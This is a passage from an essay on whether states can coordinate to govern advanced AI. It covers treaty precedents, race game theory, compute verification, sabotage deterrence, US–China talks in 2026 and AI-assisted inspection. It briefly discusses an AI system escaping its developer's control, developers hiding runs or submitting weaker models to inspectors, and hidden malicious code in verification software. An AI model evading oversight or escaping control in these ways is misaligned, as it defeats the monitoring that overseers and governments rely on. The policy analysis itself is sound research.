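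Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that are similar in wealth, political system and other respects. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how well these corrections work. They took 94 analyses from 16 published studies of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added each country's membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor. By chance alone, membership should have appeared to matter in about 10% of the analyses, but it did so in 34%. In some, joining seemed to reduce torture or lengthen people's lives. Testing membership in a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly implausible results. The usual statistical remedies didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

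Countries that join the WTO may already be more stable or better governed than others in ways that researchers can't measure, which casts some doubt on the good results for trade treaties in the 2022 review. The disappointing results for other kinds of treaties are harder to dismiss, since this kind of selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is. But selection can also make a treaty look less effective. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties because they gain diplomatic credit and face little penalty for breaking them.

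Many of the historical cases involve some selection too. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never tried to build a bomb. Governments that choose their own climate targets can promise what they already expect to achieve. It's hard to estimate the effect of the Montreal Protocol by comparing countries, because every country joined. But CFC production had been growing again before 1987, and without the protocol's fund and trade restrictions, poorer countries would have had little reason to stop using cheap chemicals.

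### The cases on five measures

The table rates each case on how many states had to take part for it to succeed, how much they valued what they gave up, how easily others could check compliance, what happened to states that cheated, and how long the arrangement lasted. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | States needed | Value of what they gave up | Ease of verification | Enforcement | Duration |
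|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallpox eradication** | Every infected country | Very low | Easy | None | 1967–1980, with a lasting result |
| **Montreal Protocol** | A few producers at first, then nearly all states | Low, thanks to substitutes | Fairly easy | Trade restrictions, plus aid for poorer members | Since 1987 |
| **Climate agreements** | The largest emitters | High | Fairly easy | Very weak | Since 1992 |
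| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Every state able to build a bomb | Low for most, very high for a few | Moderate | Sanctions and pressure from great powers | Since 1970 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Every state with a programme | Moderate | Very hard | Almost none | Since 1975, though Moscow broke it for years |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Every state with a stockpile | Moderate | Moderate | Loss of rights, possible sanctions | Since 1997 |
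| **US–Russian nuclear limits** | Two | Moderate, because each kept enough to deter the other | Fairly easy while inspections lasted | The other side could rearm | 1972–2026, with gaps |
| **Baruch Plan** | Two at first, then all | Very high | Very hard | Punishment without a veto | Never began |

Coordination has depended surprisingly little on the number of states involved. Smallpox eradication succeeded even though it needed dozens of countries, while the Baruch Plan failed because two could not agree. The value of what states give up matters more. They gave up little in the clearest successes, and where they would have had to give up a lot, they made either weak promises, as on climate, or none. Verification matters most when a state could gain a military advantage by cheating. The table covers only eight cases, which differ in many other ways, so it can't show precisely how much each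 factor matters.

### What realists and institutionalists can take from the record

A realist would expect much of this. The great powers gave up only weapons they could spare, not the ones that made them great powers. They ran the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely in their own interest, and New START collapsed when relations between the United States and Russia broke down. The Soviet biological programme is especially good evidence for Mearsheimer's warning that a state which trusts the wrong partner in military matters may discover its mistake too late.

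Institutionalists can reply that power alone doesn't explain why agreements on similar subjects had different results. Chemical and biological weapons are both terrible and of doubtful use to a nuclear power, but only the chemical weapons convention, the one with inspectors, led governments to destroy large stockpiles under outside supervision. The Montreal Protocol also relied on its fund and trade rules to bring in poorer countries. The end of New START doesn't settle the argument either, since inspections had worked for years between rival governments that each had thousands of nuclear warheads.

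Rules and inspections have made a difference where states already wanted roughly the same result and mainly needed reassurance or help with the cost. There is little evidence that rules and inspections can make a great power give up something it considers vital. Premise 5 of the objection, that states don't coordinate well enough to decide together, is therefore false for smallpox and the ozone layer but still plausible for the most powerful weapons.

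### Has humanity ever held back a decisive weapon?

A decisive military technology would let a state defeat or coerce rivals that lack it. There is no clear case in which all the leading military powers knew how to build such a weapon, believed it would be decisive and still agreed to do without it. The Baruch Plan was the most serious attempt at such an agreement, but the United States and the Soviet Union both tested hydrogen bombs within a decade.

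Biological and chemical weapons don't meet the description. Germs are slow and hard to control, and troops with masks and protective suits can survive most chemical attacks. The nuclear powers could also give up both and still deter an attack. Missile defence is a better candidate, because a state that could reliably shoot down its enemy's missiles might attack without fearing retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences to two small sites each. But neither knew how to build a defence that would work against a large attack, and both could overwhelm one cheaply by adding warheads. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller attacks.

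The restraint of states without nuclear weapons is more impressive. Germany and Japan could have built them decades ago and chose not to. But their restraint depended on the protection of the United States, which kept its own nuclear weapons.

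## Whether governing advanced AI needs coordination without precedent

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would require states to give up a decisive weapon together, while others would require little more than a telephone line between governments. Whether AI needs unprecedented coordination therefore depends on how much states must do together to keep people safe.

### Four proposals, from a hotline to a halt

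The most modest proposal is a hotline that governments would use to warn each other of AI incidents, such as a system escaping its developer's control or attacking foreign computers without orders. There are precedents for this. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, and governments agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents in 1986, after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had admitted that accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. An AI accident may leave no trace abroad, so a government could hide one more easily. A call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.

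Shared testing standards would require somewhat more of governments. They would have to agree on how developers should check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but no state would have to stop building anything. Aviation is a good precedent. Nearly every country accepts common safety standards through a United Nations agency, and the United States refuses new routes to airlines whose home countries supervise them badly. AI tests are harder to share, because a detailed test for dangerous knowledge may itself contain some of that knowledge. A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses privately.

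An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, would send officials into data centres to check that developers kept to agreed limits. The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which have the leading companies. Great powers have let foreign inspectors in before, under the START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those inspectors counted missiles or watched governments destroy weapons they could spare, but AI inspectors would examine the most closely guarded work of a very valuable industry.

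A verified halt to superintelligence would demand the most coordination. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Inspectors would supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train stronger ones. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor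 them. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and could use force as a last resort against a state that went ahead.

The table rates what each of these proposals would need, using the measures used earlier for past treaties. The ratings are again rough judgements.

| | States needed | Value of what they would give up | Ease of verification | Enforcement needed | How long it must last |
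|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident hotline** | Two at first | Very low | Hard, since a state can keep quiet | None | As long as both find it useful |
| **Shared testing standards** | The few with leading developers | Low | Moderate | Loss of access to markets | Indefinitely, with frequent revision |
| **Inspectorate** | Every state with large data centres | Moderate | Moderate | Sanctions, including against great powers | Indefinitely |
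| **Verified halt** | Every state that could gather enough chips | Very high | Fairly easy for large data centres, very hard for research | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | Until someone finds a safe method |

Hotlines and testing standards need only the kinds of coordination that states have already managed elsewhere. An inspectorate is close to the limit of what states have managed. Each part of it has some precedent, but no inspectorate has combined regular access to the great powers' most valuable technology with penalties that those powers could not veto.

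The halt would be unprecedented mainly because of how much the great powers would give up. If superintelligence is as powerful as its advocates and critics both expect, the United States would give up a lead in the most important technology of the century, and China would give up its chance to overtake. Verifying the research ban would also be unprecedented. The number of states is less of an obstacle, since the smallpox campaign needed dozens of countries.

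A halt would be easier than the Baruch Plan in one respect, because nobody has superintelligence yet and so nobody would have to hand it over. But governments could still argue about the order of steps, such as whether the leading country should stop before the others have declared all their chips.

Premise 5 of the objection, that states don't coordinate well enough to decide together, is therefore weak if hotlines and common tests would be enough, but much stronger if a halt is necessary.

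### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws around 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

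Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state could hardly keep a superintelligence project secret for this reason. They add that rivals watching data centres from above learn only what they could already find out. Inspections under the Baruch Plan would have revealed more than that.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions with an old one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. A developer would save snapshots of a model at various stages of training and record the steps between them. Inspectors would rerun some of those steps to see whether they produced the next snapshot. They would also check a random sample of chips to see whether each had been working on a declared run. The sample could be fairly small. If 1% of the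 chips in a data centre were doing undeclared work, inspectors who checked 300 of them would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

That works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. Smugglers have already taken restricted chips into China, and a government could do the same on a larger scale. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, but 1,000 would need only a month. A thousand chips use about as much power as a large office building, so satellites would probably miss them. This helps explain why MIRI's draft sets such a low limit on unmonitored chips, although it also means inspectors must track many more owners.

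Algorithms are even harder to control. A researcher can describe a better training method in a few pages and test it on a handful of chips. Suppose such improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a limit that was once safe would no longer be safe. For this reason, MIRI's researchers want to ban some research, but they admit that new methods of building AI could still make their agreement less effective. The nearest precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union managed to hide its biological weapons programme and an AI research group could be far smaller.

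Katzke and Futerman draw on two studies of arms control to explain which technologies states can agree to limit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that such monitoring is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all AI to work. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and states could keep their military AI in other buildings. They accept that this could change if developers learned to train a model across many small sites or with far fewer chips.

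Their distinction is clearest for a secret government project. It is less clear for the leading AI companies, which improve their models one version at a time and sell each version to the public. If one of those versions might turn out to be superintelligent, inspectors would have to decide which ordinary product was too advanced to allow. Governments would then be limiting products their economies already depend on.

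### What kind of game the race is

Verification needs to be more reliable when a state could gain more by cheating. In the earlier missile example, where *T*, the temptation to cheat, was 5, the threshold for cooperation was 0.5. Superintelligence might be a much larger prize. If *T* is 50 while *R* stays at 3 and *P* at 1, the threshold becomes (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or about 0.96. If cheating takes three years to notice, the threshold rises to almost 0.99.

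Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they assume that the other side can still retaliate once it notices the cheating, and a state that already had superintelligence might be able to prevent that. But a state that cheats gains the advantage only if it finishes the project. If its rivals find out before then and can stop it or catch up, most of the temptation to cheat disappears. Monitoring therefore has to detect the project before it is finished, which may leave little time. A government that took over a data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

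In November 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. People who favour such a race often assume a prisoner's dilemma in which China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, so the United States should build it first. Katzke and Futerman try to refute them using their own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

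Katzke and Futerman argue that if those assumptions are true, a race would be dangerous even for the leading state. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. The advantage would also have to come from a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. That would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. If the developers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over others, and might be able to seize power.

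Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, the same game as Jervis's stag hunt. Each state prefers joint restraint to everything else, and will race only if it expects the other to. The following payoffs, with state A's first, are an example:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is at least as good if

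4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which gives *p* ≥ 2/3.

A doesn't need to be certain that B will hold back, so verification doesn't have to be perfect. The more the two states value joint restraint, the less trust they need. In one example from Katzke and Futerman, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Restraint therefore makes sense for A if *p*, the probability that B holds back, is at least 1/9. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational governments might need inspections mainly to establish trust at the start, since each would know that the other had no reason to cheat.

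That goes too far, because two rational governments can also get stuck in a race. If each thinks the other will probably race, racing is the best response for both, and neither can end the race alone. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% risk that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it will build, even though it knows that this could end human life. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the risk of China building one below 10%.

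Which of the two games governments face depends largely on how confident they are that they could control what they built. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 to a state that keeps control and nothing to a state that loses it. A government that gives itself a 30% chance of keeping control values racing alone at 3, as in the table, and prefers joint restraint, which is worth 4. A government that gives itself a 60% chance values racing alone at 6, more than joint restraint, and is back in a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma holds only if both sides are worried about losing control, and one of them may be wrong about how worried the other is. Better methods of controlling AI could make a halt harder to keep, though they would also make it less necessary.

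Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only if progress is sudden. They think gradual progress would let other countries keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. But AI systems that improved gradually could still become dangerous, for instance by slowly taking over the work people now do. Governments would then have weaker reasons to stop, and inspectors would find it harder to say what counted as a violation.

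### Threatening sabotage instead of agreeing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy that accepts international anarchy. It argues that no great power will let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close could sabotage the project, starting with spying and hidden cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try to gain such dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation of the great powers.

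Sabotage makes the prize harder to win. In the trust dilemma above, suppose a state that raced alone had a 50% chance of being sabotaged and left with nothing. Racing alone would then be worth 1.5 instead of 3. For cooperation to be worthwhile, A would need to believe only that B had a 44% chance of holding back, compared with 67% before. In the prisoner's dilemma with a prize of 50, sabotage would have to succeed more than 94% of the time to bring the expected prize below the 3 units a state gets from cooperating. Threats of sabotage might therefore support an agreement between frightened governments, but they would have to be extremely reliable to stop a government that was sure it would win.

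Katzke and Futerman also expect that rivals would attack a superintelligence project, but they treat this as a reason not to race. They point out that a government might wrongly think it could keep such an attack limited. They also mention a war game about a race for transformative AI, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game may be more reckless than real leaders, but there are real cases of sabotage too. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have damaged Iranian centrifuges with a computer virus around 2010, and they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them.

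Timing makes this kind of deterrence less stable than the nuclear kind. A country with missile submarines can wait until an enemy has attacked, because its submarines will survive. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and it may not know how close the rival is. If it waits too long, it loses its deterrent. In Jervis's terms, this is closer to a world where attack has the advantage. The situation might become safer if governments agreed on which projects would provoke an attack, built their data centres far from cities and had a way to talk in a crisis. These steps would need some coordination, but much less than a halt.

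### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no other official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva, as the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

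Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during trade talks in September. Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments then announced that they had established the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. Each says that the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and that the two countries will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both also promise another exchange, which the White House says will happen "by November 2026" and China's State Council says will happen "in November". The State Council calls the subject AI, while the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump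 administration's name for AI in general.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

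It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate session, but the leaders discussed AI on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account published by China's state news agency, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel.

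The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account doesn't mention it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, a phrase that appears neither in the Chinese account nor in Bessent's remarks.

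Both countries would give up little by accepting a rule that requires human involvement, since few generals want a machine to start a war. But the rule would be almost impossible to verify. A foreign inspector who could count missiles could not easily tell whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation or simply pressed a button.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said at the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

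So far, the two countries have reached the lowest of the four proposals and talked about the next. The incident channel could still help in a crisis. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, decide what counts as serious and act on a warning.

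### The United Nations

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main place for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks, and a global dialogue in which all member states can discuss AI. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

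The panel can inform governments but not tell them what to do, and the Assembly restricted both bodies to non-military uses of AI. They may help countries agree on what the dangers are, as the United Nations' climate panel has done, but they have no authority over the competition for military advantage that Katzke and Futerman worry about.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman doubts that anything stronger is likely. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), he notes that when the United Nations discussed AI at a summit in 2024, there was no appetite or money for an ambitious institution. The UN found that year that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and at least a hundred had joined none. Chesterman thinks that major international institutions come out of crises, as the United Nations came out of the Second World War.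 He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol came about quickly, but governments agreed then on what the problem was, and they do not agree on what the problem is with AI.

### What each theory would have predicted

Structural realists would expect two rivals to accept a hotline, which requires them to give up nothing and might prevent an accidental war, but to refuse limits on the technology that could decide which of them is stronger. The chip restrictions also fit Grieco's claim that a state worries about how much its partner gains. Selling China more chips would make money for American companies, but Washington fears what China would do with the chips.

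Theorists of cooperation can point out that the two countries are talking regularly again. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and plan to meet again in December, so each government has reason to care about its reputation with the other. They put AI on the agenda of their trade talks, where a government can exchange a concession on one subject for one on another. They have also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These theorists would expect the channel to build some confidence and make the next step easier.

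People who think competition shapes the long run would pay more attention to Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead. Two governments that both say AI must stay under human control are each still trying to build it faster than the other, much as Dafoe's account of military and economic competition suggests. Advocates of world government would expect this too, because either country could leave any agreement made so far.

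These events do little to settle the dispute, since all the theories allow for agreements that demand little of rivals. The theorists of cooperation would have much stronger evidence if the American or Chinese government let foreign inspectors into its leading data centres, or cancelled a training run because of an agreement. A serious accident after which nobody used the channel would favour the realists.

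### How many would have to agree

Governing AI might require only a few countries to coordinate, because few have the money, chips and expertise to build the most advanced systems. Katzke and Futerman expect that only the United States, perhaps with its allies, and China could compete to build the first superintelligence. If so, an agreement between two governments would cover most of the danger, at least at first. Washington and Moscow similarly limited their largest nuclear arsenals for decades without waiting for other countries to join.

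The number of companies is also small, and Chesterman stresses that these private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. This makes it harder to say who would have to sign an agreement, but it may make one easier to carry out, because companies, unlike states, have an authority above them. The American government can fine a company, deny it chips or forbid a product, and China's government has at least as much power over its own firms. But a government that sees its companies as national champions may protect them from rules instead of using that power.

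An agreement could also start with a short term. If Fearon is right about long agreements, a renewable two-year halt would give each side less reason than a permanent one to hold out for better terms. It would also let inspectors find out whether their methods worked. But a short halt might only delay the race, and companies could spend it stockpiling chips to use once it ended.

Falling costs are the main reason to doubt that a small agreement would be enough for long. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today, which only a government or a giant company could afford, would cost about $4 million in five years. Nearly every state could afford that, as could hundreds of universities and companies. If chips also became cheaper, even more could afford it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing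 would then have to include many more countries, or the two powers would have to force the others to comply.

The record on nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. The great powers slowed the spread of the bomb, but they were helped by the fact that no new idea has made the material for one cheap. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it in hours. Two governments could delay the first superintelligence by controlling the largest data centres, but to prevent one indefinitely they would need either much wider agreement or some way to stop the cost of building one from falling.

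## Whether AI would make coordination between states easier or harder

People negotiated, monitored and enforced every past agreement between states. They worked slowly, they couldn't inspect a rival's secrets without learning them, and they couldn't bind the governments that came after them. AI systems could do some of this work without the same limitations, so states may become better at coordinating than they have been. But AI could also speed up their rivalry and make winning far more valuable.

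### Inspectors that can forget

Private information, one of Fearon's two obstacles to agreement, often persists because a state can't prove its strength without weakening itself. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else, might one day help.

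*The Choice Transition* includes AI inspectors among several ways in which AI could improve coordination. Two governments would agree on a question, such as whether any training run in a data centre had exceeded a limit. An AI system would read all the operator's records, answer the question and then delete what it had read, which a human inspector can't do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, also propose privacy tools that would let people verify cooperation without exposing sensitive data.

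*NDAI Agreements* (2025) works out the theory for a simpler case, the sale of an invention. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. Inventors therefore reveal little, and many good deals never happen. The paper proposes that AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to stop even the computer's owner from seeing or changing what a program does. The program releases the deal if the agents reach one and otherwise deletes the whole conversation. In the model, the inventor can safely reveal the idea, even if the agents sometimes make mistakes.

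The first trials were less encouraging. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes a test in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The researchers expected confidential talks to help AI players form more and stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspected that the players couldn't tell whether the protection was real, so they ran 2,000 trials in which ten language models acted as the seller of an invention. Another model scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the researchers told the sellers that the conversation was unprotected, 0.45 when they said it was protected, and 0.47 when a technical check seemed to confirm this. When the check failed, the average fell to 0.09. Three of the models revealed less after a successful check than after an assurance alone.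 The researchers had staged the checks, and none of the conversations was actually protected.

Governments would also have to trust the inspector. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which rewards programmers for hiding malicious code in plain sight, contestants wrote software that was supposed to confirm whether an object was a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Assadi recounts that the winning program looked harmless but would accept an object containing very little nuclear material, so a state could have taken credit for dismantling fakes. AI may be better than human experts at finding such tricks, but also at writing them.

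An AI inspector would be harder to examine than a short program. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems don't yet have methods that give conclusive evidence of how a system will behave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that human inspectors with more physical access could often make up for missing technology. Governments would have to grant that access and use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand inspections at short notice, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has ever taken place.

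### Agreements that carry themselves out

AI could also help governments find agreements. Negotiators have time to consider only a few possible deals, whereas AI assistants could compare thousands and bring the best to their governments for approval. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that this could make a much larger range of binding agreements possible between states. AI could also help by giving leaders better advice. Assadi thinks the First World War might not have happened if leaders in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg had understood that they were starting a total war. In one promising early result, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that people in Britain who discussed divisive political questions tended to prefer group statements drafted by an AI to those drafted by human mediators. But those people weren't bargaining over anything they could lose.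 A government that is holding out for better terms, as Fearon describes, may tell its AI negotiator to hold out as well.

The commitment problem is harder, because it remains even when everyone knows the facts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes devices that penalize breaking a promise from devices that make breaking it impossible. It adds that a promise can depend on what others do. For example, a group of American states has promised to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined. AI systems could carry out much more complicated promises of this kind, such as a disarmament plan in which each step depends on dozens of measurements.

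States can make cheating costly by putting money in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until each side has done what it promised. Assadi mentions a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues for members of environmental treaties to deposit large sums in advance. In the earlier missile example, a state received 5 units for cheating on a partner that kept the agreement and 3 for keeping it too. A deposit of more than 2 units would make cheating unprofitable even if the two states never dealt with each other again. If a state received 50 for cheating, the deposit would have to exceed 47. The third party would also have to be able to keep the deposit from a state that cheated, which is doubtful if cheating brings military dominance. Cryptographic escrow services that need no bank or court already exist, but when Assadi wrote, people used them mainly for ransomware and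 other crimes.

More ambitiously, rivals could jointly build a machine with the power to enforce their agreement. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have called such machines "treaty bots". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers a related possibility, in which AIs bargain over the instructions for a successor they train jointly. Both ideas require each side to be sure that the other hasn't corrupted the shared project, the same difficulty that the Underhanded C Contest exposed. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve it by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because a system like today's may understand its own code no better than we understand our brains.

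Stronger commitments would not always help states coordinate. If two drivers are speeding towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* uses this example to show that commitment can be a form of coercion. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and that nobody might be able to stop these systems in a crisis. A commitment device that binds two governments only after both agree is much safer than one that either can use alone.

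### Less time and more to win

Cooperation without a sovereign depends on states expecting to deal with each other for a long time. Rapid progress in AI could shorten that time. Suppose a government gives next year's payoff 90% of the weight of this year's, but sees a 30% chance each year that a new technology will make an arms agreement irrelevant. The effective weight is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, still above the threshold of 0.5 in the missile example. If that chance is 50%, the weight falls to 0.45 and the government will cheat. AI could offset this by detecting violations sooner, so the outcome depends largely on whether monitoring speeds up as much as the technology does.

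Crises could also move too fast for diplomacy. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Governments may want a human to approve every attack, but a military that waits for approval could lose to one that doesn't.

It is hard to predict whether AI will favour attack or defence, and some inventions, such as a reliable missile shield, would help with both. Dafoe contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, its 300th warhead adds little, which helps explain why China kept a small arsenal for decades. More capable AI may keep bringing large advantages, in which case an arms race would have no similar point at which a state could safely stop.

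Dafoe uses a simple model to estimate how much risk two rivals might accept. Each keeps raising the level of danger until one gives up and the other takes the prize. A standard result is that the danger each side accepts is equivalent, on average, to a third of the prize's average value to that side. For example, if the prize is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12 to a side, its average value is 6, and the danger that side accepts is equivalent to 2 on average. Dafoe concludes that leaders would be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war if they thought winning the AI race would be as good, compared with the present, as a nuclear war would be bad. Since the third is an average, a government that placed an unusually high value on winning could accept a higher chance.

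The model assumes that leaders are rational, understand the game and can see the risks others take. Dafoe expects real leaders to do worse. Experts may disagree about how dangerous a system is, and each government may convince itself that its own project is safe and its rival's is reckless. On the other hand, the model leaves out agreements, which are the usual way for states to avoid such risks.

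Competition could also reduce human choice without a war. Companies today can make money while respecting the values of their owners and staff, partly because their competitors also employ people with consciences and can't expand overnight. *The Choice Transition* warns that companies run by AI might lack both limits, leaving much less room for anything that doesn't help a company grow. Politicians already face a mild form of this pressure. Dafoe cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took to Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up the company, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

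Dafoe adds a reason why past progress may not continue. In the industrial era, countries needed educated and fairly free workers to become rich and strong, so competition often benefited ordinary people. Governments that could replace those workers with AI would depend less on their support. *The Choice Transition* is somewhat more hopeful, because the AI systems would probably still work for some people, who could use better forecasts to agree on limits. This assumes that people keep enough authority over the systems to carry out their agreements.

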